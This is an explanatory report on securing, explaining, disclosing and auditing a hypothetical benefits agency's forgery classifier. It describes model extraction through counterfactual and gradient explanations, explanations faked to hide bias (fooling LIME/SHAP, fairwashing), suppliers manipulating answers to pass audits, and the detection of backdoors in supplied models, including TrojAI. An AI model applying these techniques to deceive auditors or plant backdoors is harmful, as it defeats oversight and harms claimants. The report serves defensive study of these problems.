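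Where the law allows them, separate thresholds are quicker. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* mentions earlier work that chose a threshold for each group in a face check. In the example above, the higher threshold spares 105 honest people in group B but lets 18 more forgeries through, or about six people spared for each extra forgery. Setting thresholds by ethnicity treats people differently because of a protected characteristic. Setting them by document type is less direct, but document type can stand in for nationality, so the agency needs legal advice on either approach. It should also monitor whether forgers switch to the documents with the higher threshold.

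Human review can reduce the harm of false alarms even when their rate stays the same. The agency could send flagged foreign documents to caseworkers trained to recognise them and set a deadline for each decision. It should record how often caseworkers clear flagged documents from each group and how long each group waits, because 150 people who wait a day may suffer less than 60 who wait a month.

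## Explaining and disclosing the system without making it easier to attack

In the invented case, the hardened classifier flags 390 genuine claimants, 150 of whom hold foreign documents. All 390 need a letter explaining what went wrong so they can fix it or contest it. A forger whose card the system flags gets the same letter and can use it to prepare a better card.

The agency also has to explain the system to the public, and in more detail to whoever audits it. The claimant, the public and the auditor need different information, and a forger could exploit some of it much more easily than the rest.

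### What an explanation gives away

An explanation can list how much each measurement counted. For the toy classifier with two measurements, that list is the weights, 0.6 for the lettering and 0.4 for the edge of the photograph. Anyone who knows the weights and the threshold of 0.50 does not need to submit a card to work out whether it will pass.

A counterfactual explanation answers a different question: what would have changed the result? It gives the claimant something to act on, but it can reveal just as much. Take the forged card with *x*₁ = 0.60 and *x*₂ = 0.50, which scores 0.56. The shortest straight-line move that gets it through lowers *x*₁ by about 0.069 and *x*₂ by about 0.046. The shortest route to a boundary meets it at a right angle, so the two reductions are in the same ratio as the weights, 3 to 2. The altered card also lies exactly on the boundary. From this one answer,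 the forger can write down the whole rule:

0.6 × *x*₁ + 0.4 × *x*₂ = 0.50

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one answer is enough to extract a linear classifier with any number of measurements, if the service uses a smooth measure of distance like this one. Other measures reveal less. If the service minimised the sum of the separate changes, it would answer "lower *x*₁ by 0.10", which reveals one point on the boundary and that lettering has the larger weight. An attacker would then need up to *p* + 1 answers for *p* measurements, or three for the toy classifier.

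The proof assumes exact answers and an attacker who can see and set every measurement, but a forger who uploads a photograph sees neither *x*₁ nor *x*₂. A letter that says "the lettering is irregular" tells the forger which feature to change but not by how much.

#### Copying larger models

For images, a common form of explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the result. The simplest kind shows the gradient. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed how an attacker can use gradients to rebuild a model. A linear model's gradient equals its weights at every input, so one query reveals them.

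A network with one hidden layer of a common type is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border with the next. The attack searches along a line for these jumps, and each one reveals the weights of one hidden unit, except for the sign. A second step recovers the signs. The number of queries grows with the number of hidden units but not with the number of pixels.

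Milli and colleagues also tested a simpler attack that trains a copy to match the target's gradients as well as its labels. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. Copying a network of the same design on the CIFAR-10 photographs took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 label queries. For two larger networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the maps to make them easier to read made practically no difference to the attack.

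Counterfactual answers matter more for a fraud-scoring model that reads form fields. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) copied models trained on data about income, reoffending and credit. Each query gave the attacker two labelled examples, one on each side of the decision boundary. With 250 queries, the copy agreed with the original on about 90% or more of cases. On the income data, an ordinary attack with 8,059 queries reached 81%. With 1,000 queries, agreement rose to between 92% and 99%, depending on the data and on what the attacker knew. An attacker who did not know how the income data were distributed still reached about 85%.

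None of the 250 queries in the experiment depended on the answer to an earlier one, so an attacker could divide them among many accounts. A forger with 300 accounts could exceed that number by getting one explained decision on each account.

Agreement can be misleading when most cases get the same answer. The original forgery classifier flags 695 of the 10,000 test claims, so a copy that passed every claim would agree with it 93% of the time but be useless to a forger. An agency that tests this attack on its own system should measure agreement on the forgeries separately.

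#### Limiting what a forger can learn

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations and found that no type of explanation is always unsafe. In one study, an attacker used counterfactual explanations to recover decision trees exactly. In another, pixel-by-pixel explanations gave too little information to help copy an image model. In a third, an attacker used gradients to copy a larger image network to 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries instead of 20 million, though the benefits agency would notice even 2.5 million claims.

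To measure how much an explanation helps an attacker, Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing the same attacker with and without it. Many studies also changed the attack method, so their results overstate how much the explanation helped. An attacker can estimate some explanations from the system's ordinary answers, so turning explanations off doesn't remove the risk.

Adding noise to an explanation may do little to prevent copying. In one test that Oksuz and colleagues describe, a simple distortion changed the copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Counterfactuals built with differential privacy, a method that adds calibrated noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record, reduced copying towards the level possible without explanations. They also made the advice less useful.

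A simpler option for the benefits agency is a letter that gives one of eight fixed reasons. The letter conveys at most three bits of information, whereas a gradient for a million-pixel colour photograph contains three million numbers. The agency can send it after a caseworker has reviewed the document, so that a forger doesn't get an instant explanation with each of the three retries.

### What an explanation reveals about other people

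Explanations can also help an attacker with membership inference, and so reveal whose records are in the training data, including the part labelled "forged".

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested whether attackers could use a model's explanations to tell which records were in its training data. Half of the records were, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Training tends to push the model's decision boundary away from the training records. A small change to one of those records therefore barely affects the model's output, and the explanation for that record shows little influence from any feature. Larger and more uneven influences suggest that the record was not in the training data.

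The attack worked on shopping records with 600 features and hospital records with 6,170. It failed on two sets of photographs and did no better than guessing on two datasets with far fewer features. The models it worked on had memorised much of their training data. The hospital model, for example, was right on 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones.

Later attacks are stronger, but their results vary. Oksuz and colleagues describe one that uses the distance to a counterfactual. On one set of credit data, it identified 5.13% of training records while wrongly naming 1% of other records, but in several other tests it was close to guessing. At those credit-data rates, an attacker who checked 1,000 people, half of them in the training data, would name about 31 and be right about 26 of them. If only 50 were in the training data, the attacker would name about 12 and be right about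 3 of them.

Explanations that show the training examples behind a decision are much riskier. Shokri and colleagues could rebuild almost an entire dataset from such explanations when each record had many features, and minorities' records were especially exposed. The agency should never show a claimant someone else's document to explain a decision. *Explanations Leak* (2026) also notes that if explanations let people identify individuals in the training data, the model itself is more likely to count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

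In *DeepLeak* (2026), Oksuz and colleagues report that clipping, masking and adding noise cut this kind of leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations and predictions lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average.

A letter can also expose its recipient's private information. If it lists the exact contribution of each form entry, someone who intercepts it may be able to reconstruct the entries. Oksuz and colleagues report perfect reconstruction for linear regression with exact contributions. In another study, explanations revealed people's race or sex even when the model had not used that information, because other features were correlated with it. The agency therefore needs to protect stored explanations as it protects the claims.

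### Explanations that mislead

An explanation can also be wrong, by accident or by design. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, explain a single decision without looking inside the model. They change the input in many ways, record how the output changes, and fit a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights show which features mattered.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that these altered inputs often look unlike real ones. They trained a detector to tell the two apart and built a classifier with two faces:

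*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks real, and *ψ*(*x*) otherwise

Here *f* is a biased rule that decides only by race or sex, and *ψ* is an unbiased rule that decides by an unrelated decoy feature. The system applies *f* to real people but mostly uses *ψ* to answer queries from LIME and SHAP. The table shows how often the attack removed race or sex from first place in the explanation.

| Data | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
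|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Crime in local communities | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Credit | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

The classifier built to fool LIME kept all the biased decisions. The one built to fool SHAP kept between 75% and 91% of them, so its owner would have to give up some of the discrimination to hide the rest. A classifier designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor gains something by using several explanation methods and not announcing them in advance.

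Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, left the unfair model alone and produced a flattering description of it. Their program searches for short lists of if-then rules that mostly agree with the model but look fairer. For each list, it adds up

(1 − *β*) × disagreement + *β* × unfairness + *λ* × length

and prefers the lists with the lowest totals. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and a higher *β* puts more weight on looking fair. On income data, the best list agreed with the model on 90.8% of cases and had a gap of 0.058, compared with 0.13 for the model itself. On reoffending data, it more than halved the gap but agreed on only 74.8% of cases, so an auditor who compared the list with actual decisions would find that one in four didn't match.

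Individual explanations were easier to fake, because a rule has to match only one person's result. For each of 2,634 women the income model had rejected, the program found a rule list with no measured unfairness. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) later showed that a flattering description can also fit decisions it was not built to explain.

#### Why a false reason defeats an appeal

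Suppose the classifier flags a genuine foreign card because it doesn't recognise the layout, but the agency writes to the claimant that the photograph is blurred. The claimant takes three sharper photographs and uses up the retries. On appeal, the reviewer checks the photographs for blur and nobody asks about the layout. The claimant may lose the appeal, and the agency doesn't learn why it is flagging foreign cards.

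An explanation can be true and still mislead. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that a decision often has several valid counterfactuals, so whoever writes the explanation can choose one that leaves out a sensitive attribute. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have secured the loan, and the applicant would have no reason to suspect discrimination.

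Detecting such manipulation is difficult. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2025 method that manipulates LIME's sampling so that auditors and affected people see the same decision against different nearby cases. It also cites a proof that detecting some manipulated explanations is computationally intractable in general, under standard assumptions. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It repeated Slack and colleagues' attack and found that AXE, a measure of explanation quality, always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. This result covers only one attack, which was not designed to fool AXE.

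A public agency's explanation also has to give a lawful reason. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, translated the eligibility rules of CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, into formal logic and used them to check the agency's stated reasons in 50 appealed cases. Some explanations looked reasonable to a human reader but did not meet the legal requirements. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla had to reconstruct the notices that gave these reasons from hearing decisions, and appealed cases aren't typical. Still, the check needs only the notice, the facts of the case and the law, so a reviewer could make it without access to the classifier. A failed check means the stated reason doesn't justify the decision, though the decision itself may still be correct.

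### Robust models can be easier to explain

Adversarial training, the method that hardened the agency's classifier, can also produce clearer saliency maps. Security and explainability can therefore improve together in some cases, although so far they have seemed to conflict.

Small changes to the inputs can move a linear model's score further when its weights are larger in total. Adversarial training therefore penalises a large total, which tends to make models drop their minor weights. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) extends this argument to neural networks, with the gradient in place of the weights. An ordinary network's saliency map looks like noise, while an adversarially trained network's map highlights a smaller number of relevant pixels.

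*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirmed the effect on photographs of clothing and everyday objects. The hardened models' maps were more stable when the images contained random noise, though some were brittle in other ways. Adding a smoothing step inside the network helped, and people rated the resulting maps as more trustworthy. These ratings don't show that the maps were accurate, since Slack and colleagues' false explanations would probably have seemed trustworthy too.

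The benefit may be limited to images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that in some other kinds of data, the features a hardened model relies on don't match patterns that people recognise, and explanations can become less faithful. It also warns that someone can alter an input to change the explanation without changing the prediction. A forger might use this to draw a caseworker's attention to the wrong part of a card.

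Hardening the classifier could therefore help the agency's caseworkers, who see both the map and the document. But that benefit doesn't justify giving claimants the map. A clear picture of the suspicious pixels would show a forger exactly where to edit, and it would help an honest claimant less than a written sentence of explanation would.

### Publishing the criteria

The public needs to know what the agency looks for, but people change their behaviour when they know the rules. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, treat this as a game with two moves. The institution first publishes a classifier *f*, which gives 1 for a favourable result and 0 otherwise. Each person then changes their features from *x* to whichever *x*′ gives the highest value of

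*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′)

where *c* is the cost of the change as a share of what the result is worth. The institution wants its decisions to match what was true of the original *x*, so it should choose a rule that still works after everyone has responded.

Suppose an agency pays a hardship grant to anyone who scores at least 50, and raising a score by one point costs 5% of the grant. People will pay for up to 20 points, so anyone with a true score of at least 30 can get the grant. If the agency raises the published threshold to 70, only people with a true score of at least 50 can afford to reach it. The decisions are accurate again, but someone with a true score of 55 now has to spend 75% of the grant to get it. If each point costs that person twice as much, because they have less help or less time, they can afford only 10 points and will miss out on a grant they are entitled to.

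In the model, every change counts as manipulation because people are assessed on their original features. An agency needs to distinguish between honest improvement, gaming and fraud. Suppose it requires unemployed people to apply for ten jobs a month. Someone who applies for more suitable jobs than before is making an honest improvement, which is what the rule is for. Someone who sends ten hopeless applications is gaming the rule, meeting its wording but not its purpose. Someone who invents ten applications is committing fraud.

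Publishing a rule affects improvement, gaming and fraud differently. Secrecy prevents improvement, because people can't work towards a rule they don't know. Gaming suggests that the criterion is a poor measure of what the agency cares about, and replacing it usually does more good than hiding it. To counter fraud, the agency needs to check claims against independent evidence, for example by asking an employer whether it received an application.

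The agency can safely publish the list of accepted identity documents and the rules for a good photograph. An honest claimant who retakes a dark picture near a window makes the document easier to classify correctly. A claimant who uses a filter to hide wear on a card is gaming the classifier, even though the card is genuine. Forgers gain little from the photograph rules, because a clearer picture also makes a forgery's faults easier to see.

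### The argument over secrecy

Agencies argue that if they disclose how a fraud detector works, fraudsters will avoid it. Experiments give this some support. The hundredfold reduction in queries that Milli and colleagues measured could make an attack practical against a portal that limits retries. Secrecy may also protect training data and a supplier's commercial interests.

The argument's main weakness is that it treats all information alike. Gradients and exact scores directly help someone search for a card that passes, but the system's purpose, the kinds of data it uses and its false alarm rates do not. Secrecy also fails against attackers who build a substitute model or learn from many attempts. An honest claimant, who makes one claim and has no substitute model, can't get around it. If that claimant doesn't know what the system checks, they can't show that it made a mistake, and the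 agency loses a chance to find the error.

#### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court considered this argument in a case about SyRI (System Risk Indication). The government used SyRI to link personal data from several public bodies and compare it with a risk model, in order to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. If a person matched, officials could file a risk report, which could lead to an investigation. The law did not require the government to tell people that such a report existed, though they could ask.

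Civil society groups and individual citizens sued the state. They described SyRI as large-scale profiling that might use self-learning methods. The state replied that SyRI only compared files to find discrepancies. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, because people could then adjust their behaviour.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. But it held that the state then has a special responsibility to balance the technology's benefits against the intrusion into private life, and that the legislation was not transparent and verifiable enough to strike a fair balance.

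The state's secrecy weakened its case in court. It had provided no verifiable information, so the court could not establish which description of SyRI was correct. The court also noted that the government had used SyRI in "problem" neighbourhoods, which created a risk of bias against people with low incomes or a migration background. Without access to the risk model, the court could not check whether the state had dealt with that risk. It also could not see how people could defend themselves against a risk report they did not know about.

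The court objected to the lack of insight into the model combined with the lack of safeguards that might make up for it, such as independent review. It did not say that governments must publish their fraud models. The state did not appeal, so no higher court has considered the judgment.

SyRI was more intrusive than the hypothetical forgery classifier. It combined many kinds of data about people who might not have applied for anything, while the classifier examines one document that a claimant has submitted. A court might therefore accept less disclosure from the benefits agency. But an agency that keeps its model secret should expect to need an independent reviewer to examine it, and should be able to show a court the reviewer's findings.

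### Public registers and their exemptions

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. The record begins with a short summary for general readers, then describes who is responsible for the tool, what data it uses, how it affects decisions, and what the risks are. The exemptions broadly follow freedom-of-information law, which can protect national security, the prevention of crime, and commercial interests. A department can leave out sensitive details and publish the rest.

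If the benefits agency were British, the crime-prevention exemption could reasonably cover the classifier's threshold and the signs of forgery it looks for. It would be much harder to justify hiding the classifier's existence or its false alarm rates.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers must register most high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them. Most entries are public, but those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control contain less information and go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. If the agency's classifier counts as high-risk, its entry would be public, but the entry for the same product at a border post could be restricted, even though a wrongly flagged traveller has at least as much need for an explanation.

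US federal agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses, apart from sensitive uses such as those in national security systems. People can request other information under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's two most relevant exemptions cover confidential commercial information, which a supplier may claim for its model, and law enforcement techniques whose disclosure could help people break the law. A benefits agency's fraud unit might rely on the second exemption if it compiled the records for law enforcement. Agencies must still release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

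A register entry is the agency's own account of its system. A claimant can learn from it that a classifier exists and whom to ask about it, but someone with better access to the system has to check that the entry is true.

### What an auditor needs to see

Auditors who can only send queries are easy to deceive. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates how many answers a dishonest supplier would have to change to pass a fairness audit. The supplier has to change more answers when it has more unfairness to hide or when the smallest group in the audit is larger. The hardened classifier flags 3% of genuine domestic documents and 10% of genuine foreign ones. If an auditor submitted the whole test set, the supplier could make the rates equal by changing 105 of the 9,500 answers for genuine documents. If the audit included only 200 foreign documents,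 changing 14 answers would be enough.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* proposes a protocol that stops the supplier from tailoring its changes to the audit's documents. The agency can get some of the same protection by sending test documents through the ordinary claims portal, mixed with real claims, so the supplier can't tell which ones belong to the audit.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that an organisation can pick an audit sample that looks representative and meets a fairness standard when its full data fail it. It recommends that auditors draw their own samples, make them large, and apply several tests of representativeness. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that larger audits and tighter limits reduce the scope for swapping in an unfair model after the audit but do not eliminate it. An auditor should therefore record the hash of the model it tested, so that the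 agency can check that the model in use is the same one.

An auditor who inspects a model's files can still miss some manipulation by its developer. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes hard manipulation, where a developer edits a model's internal numbers by hand, from soft manipulation, where the developer trains many models and presents the most convenient one. An auditor cannot detect either by querying the model. An auditor with the training data and code can detect hard manipulation, because the code would show the edits. Soft manipulation can go undetected even if the auditor fully retrains the model, because the chosen model does come from that code and data. To detect it, the auditor also needs a record of the models that the developer trained and rejected.

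What an auditor needs depends on the question being asked. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that data and computing power improved fairness estimates more than model access did. Model access was decisive for detecting manipulation, and the early layers of the network were the most useful. An auditor who wants to know the false alarm rate for foreign documents should therefore ask first for more documents, while one who suspects that the supplier is hiding something needs to see inside the model.

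### Who should receive what

The hardest disclosure decision is whether to publish the 60% detection rate under attack. Forgers would learn from it that altering an image raises their chance of success from 5% to 40%, but without it taxpayers would not know that four in ten altered forgeries get through. As a compromise, the agency could publish whether the system met its requirement, and release the detection rate once it has replaced that version of the classifier.

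Some claimants, particularly those who take the agency to court, will need more than a letter. In those cases, a judge or an independent expert could examine the model in confidence and report on the disputed point. The table shows how these choices apply to the forgery classifier.

| Who | What they should receive | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant | Notice that software flagged the document; a reason in plain words that a caseworker has checked; other evidence the agency accepts; how to get a human review | The claimant can correct or contest the result, while each letter tells a forger little about the boundary |
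| The public | The system's purpose, supplier and role in decisions; the data it uses; accepted documents and photograph rules; false alarm rates by group; how many flags caseworkers overturn; the date of the last attack test and whether the system met its requirement | People can judge whether the system is fair and worth having, and almost none of this helps a forger choose an edit |
| The auditor | The model, threshold, code and training data; records of rejected models; decision logs; full attack results; supervised access to the altered forgeries | Queries alone can't expose a manipulated model, and reliable fairness estimates need data |
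| Nobody outside the agency, its supplier and its auditors, except a court or its expert in confidence | Scores, gradients and saliency maps; the current threshold; the altered forgeries; the signals that link accounts; other claimants' documents and letters | Forgers could use the technical details to find a card that passes or to hide repeated attempts, and the personal records would expose other people |

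## Buying, approving and monitoring the system

An agency can show an auditor the model, its training data and the full attack results only if it has them. When the agency buys a classifier, the supplier holds most of this evidence. The agency's leverage to get it is greatest before it signs the contract.

### What the contract should secure

| Evidence | Terms for the forgery classifier |
|---|---|
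| Test access | A test copy without the normal query limits, and the right to let an outside laboratory examine the model's files in confidence |
| Attack results by group | Detection of altered forgeries and the false alarm rate for domestic and foreign documents, at the threshold the agency will use |
| Provenance | The source and hash of every dataset and base model, and the name of each company that trained or modified the model |
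| Notice of changes | Warning before any change to the model, threshold or image processing, with the old version available until the agency has tested the new one |
| Incident reports | A deadline for reporting stolen files, tampered data and successful attacks, including attacks on other customers |

Incidents at other customers matter because those customers may use the same model. In June, NIST quoted its scientist Apostol Vassilev as saying that attackers who find a weakness in one company's system usually exploit it in other companies' systems soon after.

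In the United States, OMB's memorandum M-25-22 covers how federal agencies buy AI. It requires them to settle who owns the data and intellectual property, avoid dependence on one supplier, and stop suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data without consent. Contracts for high-impact AI must also let the agency carry out the minimum practices in M-25-21, the companion memorandum. An agency can use this requirement to justify asking for test access, but it still has to specify which attacks to test.

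The General Services Administration (GSA) has written standard contract wording for AI. An early draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for any AI capability. It cited M-25-22 in defining "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) shows that GSA had put "Large Language Model" in the clause's title by August.

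GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its regulations, effective 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments of a language model and suspend its use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. The blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the clause's combination of notice of changes, access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer.

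A forgery classifier is not a language model, so the clause may not cover it. The benefits agency could borrow the wording but would need to close two gaps. First, the seven-day notice applies only to changes that make a system worse. The hardened classifier catches more altered forgeries than the original, so a supplier could sincerely call it an improvement. If the supplier had never measured false alarms by group, it would not know that the rate for foreign documents had risen from 4% to 10%. The agency should therefore ask for notice of every change.

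The second gap concerns subcontractors. Will reports that the contractor must pass the clause's requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data. A company that trained the base model years earlier may never handle that data, yet it had the best opportunity to plant a backdoor. The contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, but this does not guarantee that it will obtain any particular evidence.

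### Why backdoors in supplied models are hard to find

A supplier often starts with a model that somebody else trained and adapts it to the customer's task. Vassilev and colleagues list tampering with such a model as a supply-chain attack (NISTAML.051). Early research on image classifiers showed that a backdoor can survive the adaptation, so the supplier may deliver a backdoored product without knowing it.

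The largest public attempt to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. It began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. NIST helped train collections of clean and backdoored models and kept the test models hidden. Research teams submitted software that estimated the probability that each model contained a backdoor.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods for detecting trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the tester has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that pushes many different inputs towards the same wrong answer. It was arguably the more successful method, but it takes far more computing and assumes the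 trigger is small and consistent. A colour filter over the whole image would not fit that assumption. A buyer who can only send queries to the model cannot use weight analysis and would struggle to use trigger inversion.

The teams' results look good at first. The usual measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. In the image-classifier rounds, trigger inversion had AUCs between 0.61 and 0.93, depending on the team and the round.

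A detector with a high AUC may still not help a buyer much. If its scores for backdoored and clean models follow normal curves with equal spread, an AUC of 0.91 means it can catch about 73% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 models on the market have a backdoor. The detector would flag about 7 of them and miss about 3. It would also flag 99 clean models, so about one flag in 15 would be correct.

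Detectors also transferred poorly. One team did well on image classifiers from the third round but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Some teams later improved on this, but NIST warns that a leaderboard score measures a detector's performance only on the dataset used, not its general quality.

Most of the test models had backdoors that worked nearly every time, but a forger with hundreds of accounts could manage with a less reliable one. Reese and colleagues tested detectors on language models with less reliable backdoors. In one task, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. In another, four detectors had perfect scores on the original models, but the worst of them did little better than guessing on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. These numbers don't apply directly to image classifiers, but they show that a detector can fail on backdoors unlike those it was built to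 find.

A clean model can also develop something like a backdoor by accident. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural Trojans" and found that they caused false positives. The benefits agency needs to fix a shortcut that lets forgeries through whether or not someone planted it, but the cause matters if the agency wants to blame the supplier.

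Removing a backdoor is also difficult. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success it removed by the share of clean accuracy it kept. One repair method for image classifiers scored 0.94, which could mean it removed 96% of the attack's success and kept 98% of the accuracy. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. A contract should therefore entitle the agency to a replacement from a different source, as well as a repair.

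They recommend a dedicated red team or certification body, provenance checks, input filtering and continuous monitoring. The benefits agency can add its separate check of document numbers against a register, because a trigger planted in the classifier does not affect the register.

### Buying assurance from outside

An agency that lacks the skills for this work could hire someone to do it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) set out the UK government's plans to develop a market for such services. It counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, and said the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the government removed barriers to AI adoption. Independent assurance firms were a relatively small part of the market.

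It is unclear whether the roadmap is still government policy. GOV.UK now labels it as first published under the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, which neither withdraws it nor confirms that the present government will carry it out.

*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), published by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, suggests that supplier and customer fill in a "system card" together. The card covers the system's purpose and legal compliance, its supply chain, performance and security, ethical questions, and what needs updating over time. The completed card would serve as the assurance case. Guidance would set the standard of evidence, trained reviewers would assess the evidence, and contracts would require suppliers to disclose information they would otherwise withhold.

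Powell and Oswald based the proposal on 28 interviews and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. They illustrated it with hypothetical cases and said the technical side, especially AI security, needed more work. One interviewee called the origin of data the "biggest issue" with third-party AI, partly because copyright worries discourage suppliers from disclosing it. The requirement for trained reviewers is the proposal's most useful point for other agencies, because a detailed card helps little if nobody at the agency can judge the quality of the attack test.

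### An assurance case for the forgery classifier

Suppose the benefits agency set three requirements before testing:

- The classifier must catch at least 70% of altered forgeries, both of domestic and of foreign documents, at the lower end of the 95% interval.
- It must flag no more than 5% of genuine claimants in either group.
- Everyone it flags must receive a notice, a reason that a caseworker has checked and a chance of human review.

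The central claim is that the classifier meets these requirements when an outsider who cannot see the model edits the image and can retry three times. The agency can divide that claim into parts and record the evidence for and doubts about each part.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Remaining doubts |
|---|---|---|
| It resists altered forgeries | The original version catches 60% and the hardened version 80%, in both groups | Someone may find a better attack; one forger may use many accounts |
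| It treats both groups acceptably | The original flags 2% of domestic and 4% of foreign documents; the hardened version flags 3% and 10% | The agency has no results by race or skin tone |
| People can contest a flag | Letters give one of eight fixed reasons after a caseworker's check | The stated reason may not be the model's real one |
| Nobody tampered with the model | The supplier listed its sources, and the hashes match | A matching hash does not rule out an earlier backdoor |
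| It will keep working | The agency has a monitoring plan and a date for the next test | Nobody has tried the plan on live claims |

On this evidence, the claim is false for both versions, because the original fails the attack requirement and the hardened version fails the false alarm requirement.

The independent reviewer first objects that the three-retry limit applies to each claim, while one forger may hold hundreds of accounts. The reviewer asks for the longer test, with 1,000 queries per forgery, and for evidence that the portal can link accounts belonging to one person.

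The second objection concerns the 75 forgeries of foreign documents. The hardened version caught 60 of them, and the interval of 71% to 89% just meets the attack requirement. If the forgeries came from shared templates, as in the earlier calculation, the interval would widen to about 62% to 98%, and the hardened version would fail the requirement for that group too. The agency needs either to show that the forgeries came from many sources or to collect more of them.

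The reviewer also points out that nobody tested the system against an attacker who had stolen the model. The agency had put that attacker outside its main requirement, so this objection doesn't defeat the claim. But the official needs to know that the case doesn't cover such an attacker.

#### The official's choice

Rejecting the classifier is not automatically the safe option, because the agency then keeps its previous check, which also makes mistakes. In the University of Reading's research, for example, border guards often made mistakes with morphed photographs. The official should ask for the old check's results on the same forgeries before comparing it with the classifier.

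A combination of the two versions gives the official another option.

| Option | Altered forgeries caught: domestic | Altered forgeries caught: foreign | Genuine claimants flagged: domestic | Genuine claimants flagged: foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original for everyone | 60% | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Hardened for everyone | 80% | 80% | 3% | 10% |
| Hardened for domestic, original for foreign | 80% | 60% | 3% | 4% |

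The mixed option meets both numerical requirements for domestic documents. For foreign ones, it meets the false alarm limit but lets through 30 of the 75 altered forgeries, and forgers would soon learn to use foreign documents. Sending every foreign document to a caseworker might catch these forgeries, but all 1,500 genuine holders, whom the mixed option is meant to spare, would then have to wait, compared with 150 under the hardened version.

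The agency could instead check foreign claimants against immigration records. To meet the attack requirement, this check would have to stop at least 15 of the 30 forgeries that the original passes. It could wrongly stop at most 15 more genuine claimants, because the original already flags 60 and the 5% limit allows 75.

The official could reasonably approve the mixed option with limits. The system would handle domestic documents for six months, starting after the longer test. Foreign documents would stay on the old process until the records check had passed its own test and lawyers had approved the separate treatment. Meanwhile, the developer would retrain the hardened version on additional genuine foreign documents. If the longer test shows that patient forgers usually succeed, the official should refuse approval.

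#### How the case can become paperwork

A much more reassuring document could report the same results truthfully but leave out the forgeries that get through and the 10% false alarm rate for foreign documents. It might say only that the hardened classifier is 95.1% accurate under attack, that its overall false alarm rate is 4.1%, below the 5% limit, and that an independent reviewer has examined the adversarial tests.

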